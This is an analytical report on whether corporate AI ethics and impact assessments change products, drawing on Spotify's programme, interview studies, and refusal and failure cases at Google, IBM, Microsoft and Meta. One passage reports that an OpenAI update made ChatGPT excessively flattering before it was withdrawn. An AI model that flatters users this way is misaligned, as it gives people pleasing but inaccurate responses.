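The company supported the research, and several of the researchers had close ties to it. At least two appear to have worked on the programme. The paper does not name the company, but its author notes list two of the five researchers as Spotify researchers and a third, Cramer, as Spotify's former director of algorithmic impact and responsibility.

Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice*, a 2022 company blog post, appears to describe the same programme. By then Spotify had assessed more than 100 systems in less than a year. The 2024 paper's references list Ashar and Cramer as the post's authors, and they use "we" when describing the programme.

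All five results in the paper had already appeared in the post, some in almost the same words. The list therefore looks like the company's own summary of its programme rather than something the researchers measured independently. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the assessments contain trade secrets.

The researchers are more convincing about what went wrong, because they had helped run the programme and had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. They sorted the obstacles into three groups.

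| Group | What teams reported |
|---|---|
| Technical matters and methods | They didn't know how to evaluate fairness, and had no agreed baseline or threshold for acting. Some systems had to respond within a tenth of a second, which limited the analysis they could run. |
| Infrastructure and operations | They had inherited old systems that they did not fully understand, lacked suitable data, or depended on another team to fix a problem. |
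| Resources and priorities | They lacked time and engineers, and the work competed with other commitments. |

Most of these obstacles would hold up a team after it had noticed a possible harm. The team could record the problem and promise to deal with it, then fail to get an engineer to do the work. Spotify adds that changing one system may not have the intended effect, because what a listener hears depends on many systems working together.

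### What 161 studies can and cannot show

One company's experience may be unusual, so studies that measured the effects of assessments at many companies would help. Deng and colleagues reviewed research on responsible AI work in industry, which includes much more than impact assessments. Their review shows how few studies could measure these effects across many companies.

| Method | Studies using it | Share of the 161 |
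|---|---:|---:|
| Interviews | 106 | 66% |
| Surveys | 28 | 17% |
| Workshops | 26 | 16% |
| Observing and questioning people as they work | 3 | 2% |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | 1% |

The categories overlap, since 18 of the workshop studies also used interviews. The interview studies averaged 27 participants and the surveys averaged 201, although a few very large surveys raise the survey average.

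Interviews are a good way to learn how people work and what gets in their way. An engineer can explain that her team dropped a fairness test because the data arrived too late, a reason no release record would include. But she can't know what her team would have done without an assessment, and interviews with 27 people can't show how often assessments change products across an industry.

Assessed products need to be compared with similar unassessed ones because a company might have made many of the same changes anyway. Suppose a company assesses 100 products and changes 30 of them before launch. If it also changes 25 of 100 similar products that it did not assess, because engineers fix problems anyway, the assessments explain only about five of the 30 changes. A researcher who interviewed only the people who assessed the first 100 products would miss this.

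In one of the reviewed studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had come to be treated as more important. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of a trend than interviewing different people each time, but it still measures opinions about the industry, not what companies released.

Part of the shortage comes from how Deng and colleagues chose studies. They included only research with human participants, so they would have left out a study that used only release records to compare products before and after an assessment. Such studies are probably rare anyway, because companies seldom show outsiders those records.

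Their search also ended in August 2025. The newer tests covered earlier (the Privy experiment and the workshops on a chatbot companion and a kidney-allocation system) measured the quality of assessments but didn't follow any product to its release. Better assessments may well lead to better products, but these tests can't show that they do.

Deng and colleagues want researchers to test such methods inside companies and follow teams for longer. A company could do this fairly cheaply when it introduces assessments. If it planned to assess 200 products, it could choose 100 at random to go first and compare the two groups after six months. This would be more informative than another hundred interviews, even though the company would have to exempt obviously dangerous products from the random ordering, and staff in the second group might hear about the assessments and start making changes early.

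### Projects that Google and IBM refused

Without such tests, the clearest evidence of changed decisions comes from individual cases. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) describes several, based on interviews with the people in charge of AI ethics at Google, IBM and Microsoft.

In September 2020 Google's cloud unit considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. The unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers reviewed the proposal and voted unanimously against it in October. Its members concluded that the system would have to learn from past data and so might repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

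The case is persuasive because it has a date, a reason and an obvious commercial cost. The committee also ruled out all other deals about creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem. But it told the sales team that the unit still aimed to develop credit products someday, so the decision was a postponement.

Google's company-wide review council also held back new services that read people's emotions, partly because facial expressions relate to feelings differently across cultures. In 2021 another committee put under review an existing service, released in 2015, that sorted photos of people by four expressions. Refusing a new service is probably easier than withdrawing one that customers already use.

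Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's ethics board turned down a client's request for facial recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would be good enough and would intrude less on privacy.

A refusal doesn't necessarily protect anyone, because the client can go to a competitor. US congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for social goals cite their shareholders and competitors, which he argued is why regulation is needed.

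### Voice imitation and facial recognition at Microsoft

Microsoft's voice-imitation software is the best example of a delayed release. It could copy a person's voice from a short sample, which could help people with impaired speech but also produce political deepfakes. According to Reuters, an internal panel debated the software for more than two years before Microsoft fully released it in February 2021. Microsoft had to verify that the person whose voice it copied had consented, and trained staff had to approve each purchase.

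Microsoft's best-known refusal was to a California law enforcement agency that wanted to put facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The company's president, Brad Smith, said in April 2019 that it had recently rejected the request (Claims Journal, 2019). The officers wanted to scan the face of everyone they pulled over. Microsoft concluded that police would hold a disproportionate number of innocent women and people from minorities, because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white people and men.

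Smith also said Microsoft had refused to install facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a non-profit, considered not free. Microsoft did agree to supply the technology to an American prison.

Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company handled what appears to be the same police request. The agency wanted to check drivers at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. An employee submitted all three uses for review. A group of specialists decided not to support the use at traffic stops but allowed a trial version for the prison. The conditions included human control, staff training and a further discussion with Microsoft before any other use.

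The specialists judged each use separately, which is more useful than a single verdict on facial recognition. The two accounts differ on how the case ended. Smith said Microsoft rejected the request, whereas the training page says Microsoft explained the problems and the customer decided not to go ahead. Both may be true, but a customer who gives up after a warning tests a release gate less than one who still wants to buy.

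Microsoft has described more than once how it refused a California police department's request for facial recognition in body and dashboard cameras. Biometric Update covered another of these accounts in 2023, so someone counting refusals from published reports could easily count this one three times.

Other restrictions had causes besides an assessment. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) reported Smith's promise that Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law governing it. Amazon had announced a one-year pause the day before, and IBM had said earlier that week that it would stop selling the technology. An internal review may have prepared Microsoft for the decision, but the timing suggests its competitors' announcements mattered too.

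The promise covered only US police departments, so Microsoft could still sell to police elsewhere. A Microsoft representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company offers facial recognition for law enforcement and security uses, subject to its review process, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

In June 2022 Microsoft restricted access to its facial recognition service and removed features that classified people by sensitive attributes, as it explained at the time. Customers were already using the service. Uber, for example, used Microsoft's technology to check that drivers matched their accounts, according to Fortune (2022). Microsoft made the changes to comply with a new version of its internal rules, so they are good evidence that ethics rules can change a released product, but weaker evidence about the effect of any particular assessment.

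### Problems that reviewers let through

In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters journalist, revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist had approved the rules, along with its legal, public policy and engineering staff.

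Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, according to Reuters, removed those passages after the news agency asked about them. A letter to Meta from US Senator Markey's office states instead that the company did not revise the rules until the Reuters report made them public. According to the letter, Meta later said that including the passages had been an error.

The document was a rulebook for chatbots, not an impact assessment, so it doesn't prove that an assessment failed. But it shows that approval from several departments and an ethicist can be worth very little. It isn't clear whether the approvers read the passages or, if they did, whether they objected and were overruled or saw nothing wrong. Each case would need a different remedy.

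In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. By the company's account, some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other test results were good and people who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch the wrong decision.

This was ordinary pre-release testing, not an ethics assessment, but managers faced the same choice. Testers noticed a problem they couldn't measure, and managers gave more weight to the numbers. The ranking program's developer could do the same if one reviewer had a bad feeling about how the program treated career breaks but every accuracy score looked excellent.

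### Why the published cases are misleading

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | What the company did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Google, credit scoring | Refused the project for the time being | Google told Reuters |
| Google, reading emotions | Held back new services | Google told Reuters |
| IBM, detecting fevers | Refused the client | IBM told Reuters |
| Microsoft, imitating voices | Delayed the full release and restricted use | Microsoft told Reuters |
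| Microsoft, police traffic stops | Refused this use but allowed a prison trial | Microsoft's president described it in a speech |
| Microsoft, facial recognition service | Restricted access and removed features | Microsoft announced it |
| Meta, chatbot rules | Approved them, then removed passages | Reuters reported on an internal document |
| OpenAI, flattering update | Released it, then withdrew it | Users noticed, and OpenAI published an explanation |

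In every case where a review led to a refusal or restriction, the account comes from the company itself. Refusals are good publicity, and they are hard to check when the client is not named. Microsoft, for example, declined to name the customers it had turned away. The ethics chiefs who spoke to Reuters also had a personal reason to show that their committees had real power.

Failures become public in other ways, such as leaked documents or complaints from users, but the ones that do tend to be shocking or obvious. Few journalists would report that an assessor had approved a hiring program that slightly disadvantaged carers, and the carers might never find out.

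The most ordinary results are missing from both groups. If an assessment led the ranking program's developer to stop garbling names, the company would probably not publicize the change. The table therefore doesn't show how often assessments succeed, even though it lists more successes than failures.

Hindsight adds another bias. The public learned of the doubts of OpenAI's testers because the update went wrong. Testers may have had similar doubts about many other updates that turned out to be harmless. Without knowing how often they raise false alarms, an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI was careless or unlucky when it launched the update.

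Eight cases from five companies are also far too few to show that companies have become less willing to refuse projects, even though most of the refusals happened between 2019 and 2021 and both failures became public in 2025.

### How often decisions change

The review counts from Microsoft and SAP don't show how many reviews ended in a change or a refusal.

Microsoft has processed about 1,900 Sensitive Use cases since 2019, and the cases it has published are consistent with it having refused 1% of them or 10%. The lower rate would mean about 19 refusals, many more than it has described in public, and the higher rate would mean about 190.

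Small mitigations are probably the most common result of assessments. Microsoft's system automatically gives each team a list of requirements, and some teams will have to add a safeguard to meet them. Delays and refusals are probably much rarer. Deng and colleagues found many studies in which leaders resisted responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch.

A review committee can change what a company builds without refusing anything, because product managers may never propose a product they know it will reject. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a company's assessments are weak. But a committee that approved everything would have the same record, so an outsider would need to see the ideas that teams dropped before the review to tell the two apart.

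## Why do some assessments stay on paper?

An assessment stays on paper when someone writes down a harm but the company ships the product unchanged. Teams at the streaming company often noticed a problem but lacked the time, engineers or data to fix it. Elsewhere, the review begins too late or the form covers the wrong risks.

Much of the evidence comes from privacy assessments, which companies have been running for longer than ethics assessments. Wairimu and colleagues interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries in early 2025 and reported the results in October 2026. Several had worked on more than 100 assessments each. Established methods exist, including one from the French data protection authority, but 14 of the 26 used methods they had developed for their own organisation or clients. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criteria for judging the quality of a finished assessment,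 so they would have struggled to tell whether a home-made method suited a company better than a standard one.

The findings about how organisations behave should apply fairly well to ethics assessments, since a late start or a missing budget harms either kind of review in the same way. Ethics assessments are probably worse off, because a missing DPIA can lead to a fine and a missing ethics assessment usually can't. The counts can't be applied to ethics assessments, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and then through those people's contacts, and they don't claim that the results represent even privacy professionals.

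### The review comes after the design is fixed

Five of the privacy professionals said organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought, and one of them added that starting late makes a project harder to change. But the researchers counted only three people who raised late starts as a challenge, compared with 13 who described trouble assessing risks or carrying out mitigations.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how little a late review can change. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, can flag papers that raise ethical concerns, but by then the authors have usually collected their data and run most of their experiments, much as a product team has built its product by the month before launch. The study compared 446 flagged papers that the conference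 had rejected or the authors had withdrawn with the versions the authors released later.

| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

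The share of papers without a real change, 83%, may overstate how often ethics review fails. In most of the 25 histories, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and some concerns may have been mistaken. The study also leaves out papers that the conference accepted and projects that the authors abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the reviewers.

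Product teams face the same temptation as researchers to change only the wording, although a researcher can try another conference and a product team usually can't pick another ethics committee. If a reviewer raised career breaks a month before the applicant-ranking program went on sale, the easiest response would be to add a line to the manual telling recruiters to consider them carefully.

### The form asks about risk to the company

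Some of the privacy professionals described voluntary privacy assessments as a way to manage the organisation's own risks. One described these assessments as "focused on the impact on the organisation". A DPIA is legally supposed to consider the people whose data the organisation uses, but according to Wairimu and colleagues, interviewees saw DPIAs shifting towards the organisation's own risks too. When asked about the benefits of DPIAs, 24 of the 26 interviewees mentioned benefits to the organisation, and 15 mentioned benefits to the people whose data it held.

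It is harder to say how many of them saw this as a problem, because the researchers put it in a broad category of organisational and cultural challenges, which 23 people mentioned. That category also includes small budgets, poor training and reluctance to start an assessment at all.

The career-break problem would score low on a form about business risk, because a rejected applicant who never learns that a program ranked her is unlikely to sue.

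The wording of the questions also matters. A privacy consultant in the study warned about screening forms where the only question is whether a project uses personal data. Staff can answer no and skip the full assessment, even if the project uses information that legally counts as personal. Asking specifically about names or fingerprints makes that harder. Similarly, the ranking program's team could honestly answer no to "Does the product discriminate?" but would have to run a test to answer "How far does a CV fall if you add a five-year gap?"

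### Nobody consults the people affected

Of the 21 privacy professionals who discussed consulting the people whose data was involved, 11 said it rarely or never happened and five said they did it. Clients saw no reason to consult, wanted to keep the product confidential, or worried about the cost of reaching what might be millions of people. Only five of the 26 recommended consultation.

These people's job was to protect the individuals concerned, so ethics assessors at a company with no legal duty to run an assessment may well consult even less. Cost is a weak excuse for not consulting, because nobody has to ask millions of people. The ranking program's developer could learn a good deal from 20 people who had returned to work after caring for a relative. The interviews don't show whether the five who consulted people had better products as a result.

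### Nobody has to act on the answer

Eleven of the privacy professionals discussed checking whether organisations had carried out the mitigations they promised. Six followed up themselves, and a seventh had negotiated the right to send in independent auditors. The other four could see little or nothing of what happened, or took no part in it. One of these four, a consultant, said that organisations put the finished assessment aside and eventually forget it.

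Assessments can also stay on paper because no team takes responsibility for them. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024) draws on interviews with 25 researchers whose experience spans 12 technology companies. It identifies four barriers to assessing harm: relations with product teams, a culture of speed, misconceptions about what "societal impact" means, and a lack of formal processes.

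Many of the researchers believed their work affected society only once it went into a product. But they often didn't know when or how a product team would use it, in one case because of non-disclosure agreements between teams at the same company. Several therefore thought the product team should deal with any harm, but product teams didn't necessarily do so. By the time one researcher had published a paper on the limitations of some AI models, the product team had already built the work into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

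Some people kept quiet because of speed and ambition. A junior researcher worried about how under-18s might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but didn't want to be "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited about it. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from telling managers about possible harms.

All but two of the 25 researchers confused effects on society with research integrity or the protection of people who take part in studies. A company that asks about effects on society could therefore get careful, sincere answers about something else. Formal processes might correct this, but several researchers said their companies had processes only for brainstorming benefits. At one company, people discussed harms mostly in "side chatter".

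Barocas and Wortman Vaughan work for Microsoft, which has its own assessment template. All the interviews took place in mid-2023. The interviewees worked in research rather than on product teams, so product managers might describe the same disagreements differently.

### Staff face too many forms

The evidence for "assessment fatigue" is thin. Only one of the 26 privacy professionals used the term. Six, including that person, worried that extra assessments under new AI laws would bring more paperwork, cost or overlap. Another five thought the EU AI Act would not affect how they did DPIAs. One welcomed more assessments because, in their view, people in IT were reluctant to do the right thing without them.

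Nine of the 26 said that organisations already see DPIAs as a burden. But only five said they had ever done a fundamental rights impact assessment, so the worry that several compulsory assessments will pile up is mostly a prediction.

Companies could combine their assessments of privacy, security, human rights and other subjects into one. Of the 23 people who discussed this idea, eight saw benefits and 13 saw difficulties. A combined assessment avoids repeated questions and can show how one risk makes another worse. One person feared it could run to 100 pages. Another suggested software that shows only the sections relevant to a project. That would shorten the assessment, but somebody would have to decide what is relevant, and the ethics section is the easiest to drop because the law seldom requires it.

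### What ethics staff give up to gain influence

Ethics staff can often get a product team to act if they choose their argument carefully. In their 2023 interviews with ethics staff, Ahlawat and colleagues found that it worked to present an ethical problem as a legal risk, a product flaw, or a public relations crisis.

The study calls the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Companies address concerns that fit one of the three arguments and postpone most others. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no legal risk in the near or medium term and the work would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

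Justifying ethics work by legal compliance or product quality narrows what the work covers. At one company, a team that had worked on explaining AI decisions to users moved to legal compliance. A member said the team was now doing the right thing for the business but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". Arguments about product quality depend on how many users are affected, so problems that affect small groups get less priority. An engineer wanted to promote local civic content, for example, but the product team resisted because such content was too small a share of the platform to affect the team's main targets.

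A fix that suits the company can do harm. One interviewee described blocking or changing an AI system's output whenever it contained certain words for people's identities. This protects the company from embarrassment but can also remove mentions of those groups.

These arguments also help ethics staff get problems measured more than they help get them fixed, because measuring a problem doesn't disrupt anyone's launch. One company added a fairness metric to its system for testing product changes. An interviewee said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

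The ranking program's ethicist could present the career-break problem as a legal risk, because women take more career breaks than men, or as a quality problem, because employers miss good candidates. These arguments might get the problem fixed, but they wouldn't help her make the case that software shouldn't rank applicants at all.

Many of the interviewees believed that a more ethical product was a better one, so they didn't feel they were compromising. For problems such as false or abusive chatbot answers, they were probably right. Crises could also have lasting effects. At one company, an emergency measure for sensitive content during periods of unrest grew into a broader project. New laws may since have widened what counts as a legal risk, but a concern that no law covers would still be hard to raise.

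### The charge of symbolic compliance

Several scholars see a more fundamental problem than late reviews and missing budgets. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that assessors construct an "impact" when they decide what to measure and who has to answer for it. Companies may therefore choose measures that are easy to understand and record but far removed from the harm people experience. For example, the ranking program's developer could report each month what share of shortlisted applicants were women, but it has no similar number for what it is like to be rejected by 40 employers without learning why.

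*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that only the company that builds a system knows enough to assess it, so even a legally required assessment leaves the company a lot of discretion. The law then depends on the cooperation of a business that wants to make money and avoid being sued.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that when privacy laws are vague and require procedures instead of results, a company's own lawyers and compliance staff decide what counts as compliance. They produce policies, documents and review processes, which judges may at first only mention, then treat as relevant evidence, and finally accept as compliance. Ahlawat and colleagues apply this argument to AI ethics. If the same thing happened with AI, a court could treat the developer's ethics committee and completed templates as proof of care without examining how the program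 ranks people.

Ahlawat and colleagues also cite less pessimistic research on privacy departments. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that privacy staff had created new norms inside their companies through internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. Each account could be true of some companies.

Selbst, one of the critics, provides part of a good reply to this charge by separating two purposes of an assessment. One is to make companies deal with harms early, which commercial pressure makes difficult. The other is to document decisions and the reasons for them, which can be useful even if companies comply half-heartedly. Suppose the ranking program's developer does nothing about career breaks. If the assessment mentions them, it is evidence that the company knew about the problem, and if it doesn't, it is evidence that nobody looked for it.

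This reply is convincing only if the record reaches someone who can use it. The UK regulator had the power to examine Snap's privacy assessment and could therefore challenge it. Even an honest ethics assessment creates very little accountability if it stays in the developer's files.

### Starting earlier, and more than once

Starting assessments earlier is the easiest remedy, and almost everyone who writes about the subject recommends it. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while researchers can still change how they collect data. A consultant in the privacy study reviewed risks during every sprint, a short work period within a software project. Neither study compared early reviews with late ones, so the case for starting earlier rests mostly on common sense.

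Early assessments have a weakness too, because there is less to assess. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a conference poster, assessors who work before release must rely on earlier uses, laboratory tests and design records. After release, they can study what the system has done. At the ideas stage, the ranking program's developer could reconsider whether to rank people at all, but it could not measure how many carers the program pushed below tenth place until employers were using it.

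### Stanford's funding gate

Since 2020, Stanford University has tested a requirement that researchers applying for certain AI grants complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive any money and begin work. In its first five years, the review involved more than 250 researchers and over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million in total, according to a submission to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024).

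Applicants write a statement about what could go wrong, whom it could affect and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines then comments on their plans and raises risks they have missed, and the applicants revise their proposal. If the panel believes no feasible safeguard is enough, it explains why to the applicants and tells the funder.

One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to find poisons. The researchers promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the review panel wanted stronger measures. After consulting policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. The panel then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

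Funding depends on the review, so it also reaches researchers who would never volunteer for it, unlike the optional services that many corporate ethics teams offer. The panel commented on problems that applicants might prefer to avoid, including the exclusion of affected communities, which was a risk in 26% of the projects.

The people who run the review wrote the submission. It gives the number of proposals and the most common risks, but not how many projects changed substantially, how many the panel opposed, or whether researchers kept their promises after receiving funding. Five years of operation show that a university can make funding depend on such a review, but they are weaker evidence that the review makes research safer.

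A company would find Stanford's approach harder to use. A grant applicant has usually built nothing yet, while a product team may have spent a year on its product and promised it to customers. Blocking a launch also loses the company revenue, a loss Stanford's funder doesn't face when it withholds a grant. Stanford reviewed about 32 proposals a year, compared with nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews at Microsoft in the latest year, so a company could give this much attention only to its riskiest products.

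A company could still tie funding to assessments in the same way. The ranking program's developer could release the engineering budget only after a first assessment and the marketing budget only after a second. Holding back the marketing budget matters because reviewers lose influence once the team has all its money, just as the conference reviewers did once they had rejected a paper.

### Owners, deadlines and publication

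A mitigation is more likely to happen if a particular person has to deliver it by a particular date. At one organisation in the study by Wairimu and colleagues, each project has a responsible person and an engineering team to carry out the mitigations. If they can't fix a high risk in time, senior leaders must formally accept it, which prevents it from being accepted by default. Another organisation let projects go ahead with unfinished mitigations and accepted the remaining risk for a limited period. That is reasonable for a flaw that garbles names, but much less so for one that could reveal an applicant's address to a violent former partner.

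A list of unfinished mitigations should also go with a technology when it changes hands. Nishi and colleagues recommend that researchers confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit a paper elsewhere, so that an independent reviewer can check what happened. Inside a company, a research team could hand over its list of unresolved harms with its model, so that the product team couldn't later say it hadn't known about them.

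Publishing assessments would let outsiders check whether companies keep the promises in them. Of the 21 privacy professionals who discussed publication, ten said organisations don't publish their DPIAs and five said they do. The objections include confidentiality and the risk of helping attackers. A summary of the main harms, the mitigations and their deadlines would avoid most of these problems, and one interviewee recommended publishing summaries. But there is little evidence that publication improves products, and companies' response to New York's hiring-audit law suggests that some will look for reasons not to publish.

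### Follow-up after release

Most of the privacy professionals who gave a timetable for reviewing old assessments said once a year. Six said organisations don't review assessments after completing them. One consultant recommended a review every four or five months but had trouble persuading clients, who thought they had finished and tended to forget about it.

A calendar reminder would solve only part of this problem, because a team can reread an assessment every year without changing anything. For companies that test product changes against a fairness metric, Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a more revealing check: counting how often a change fails the test and how often managers approve it anyway. If 12 updates to the ranking program failed in a year and managers released 11 of them, the developer would have a complete set of assessments but would have blocked only one update.
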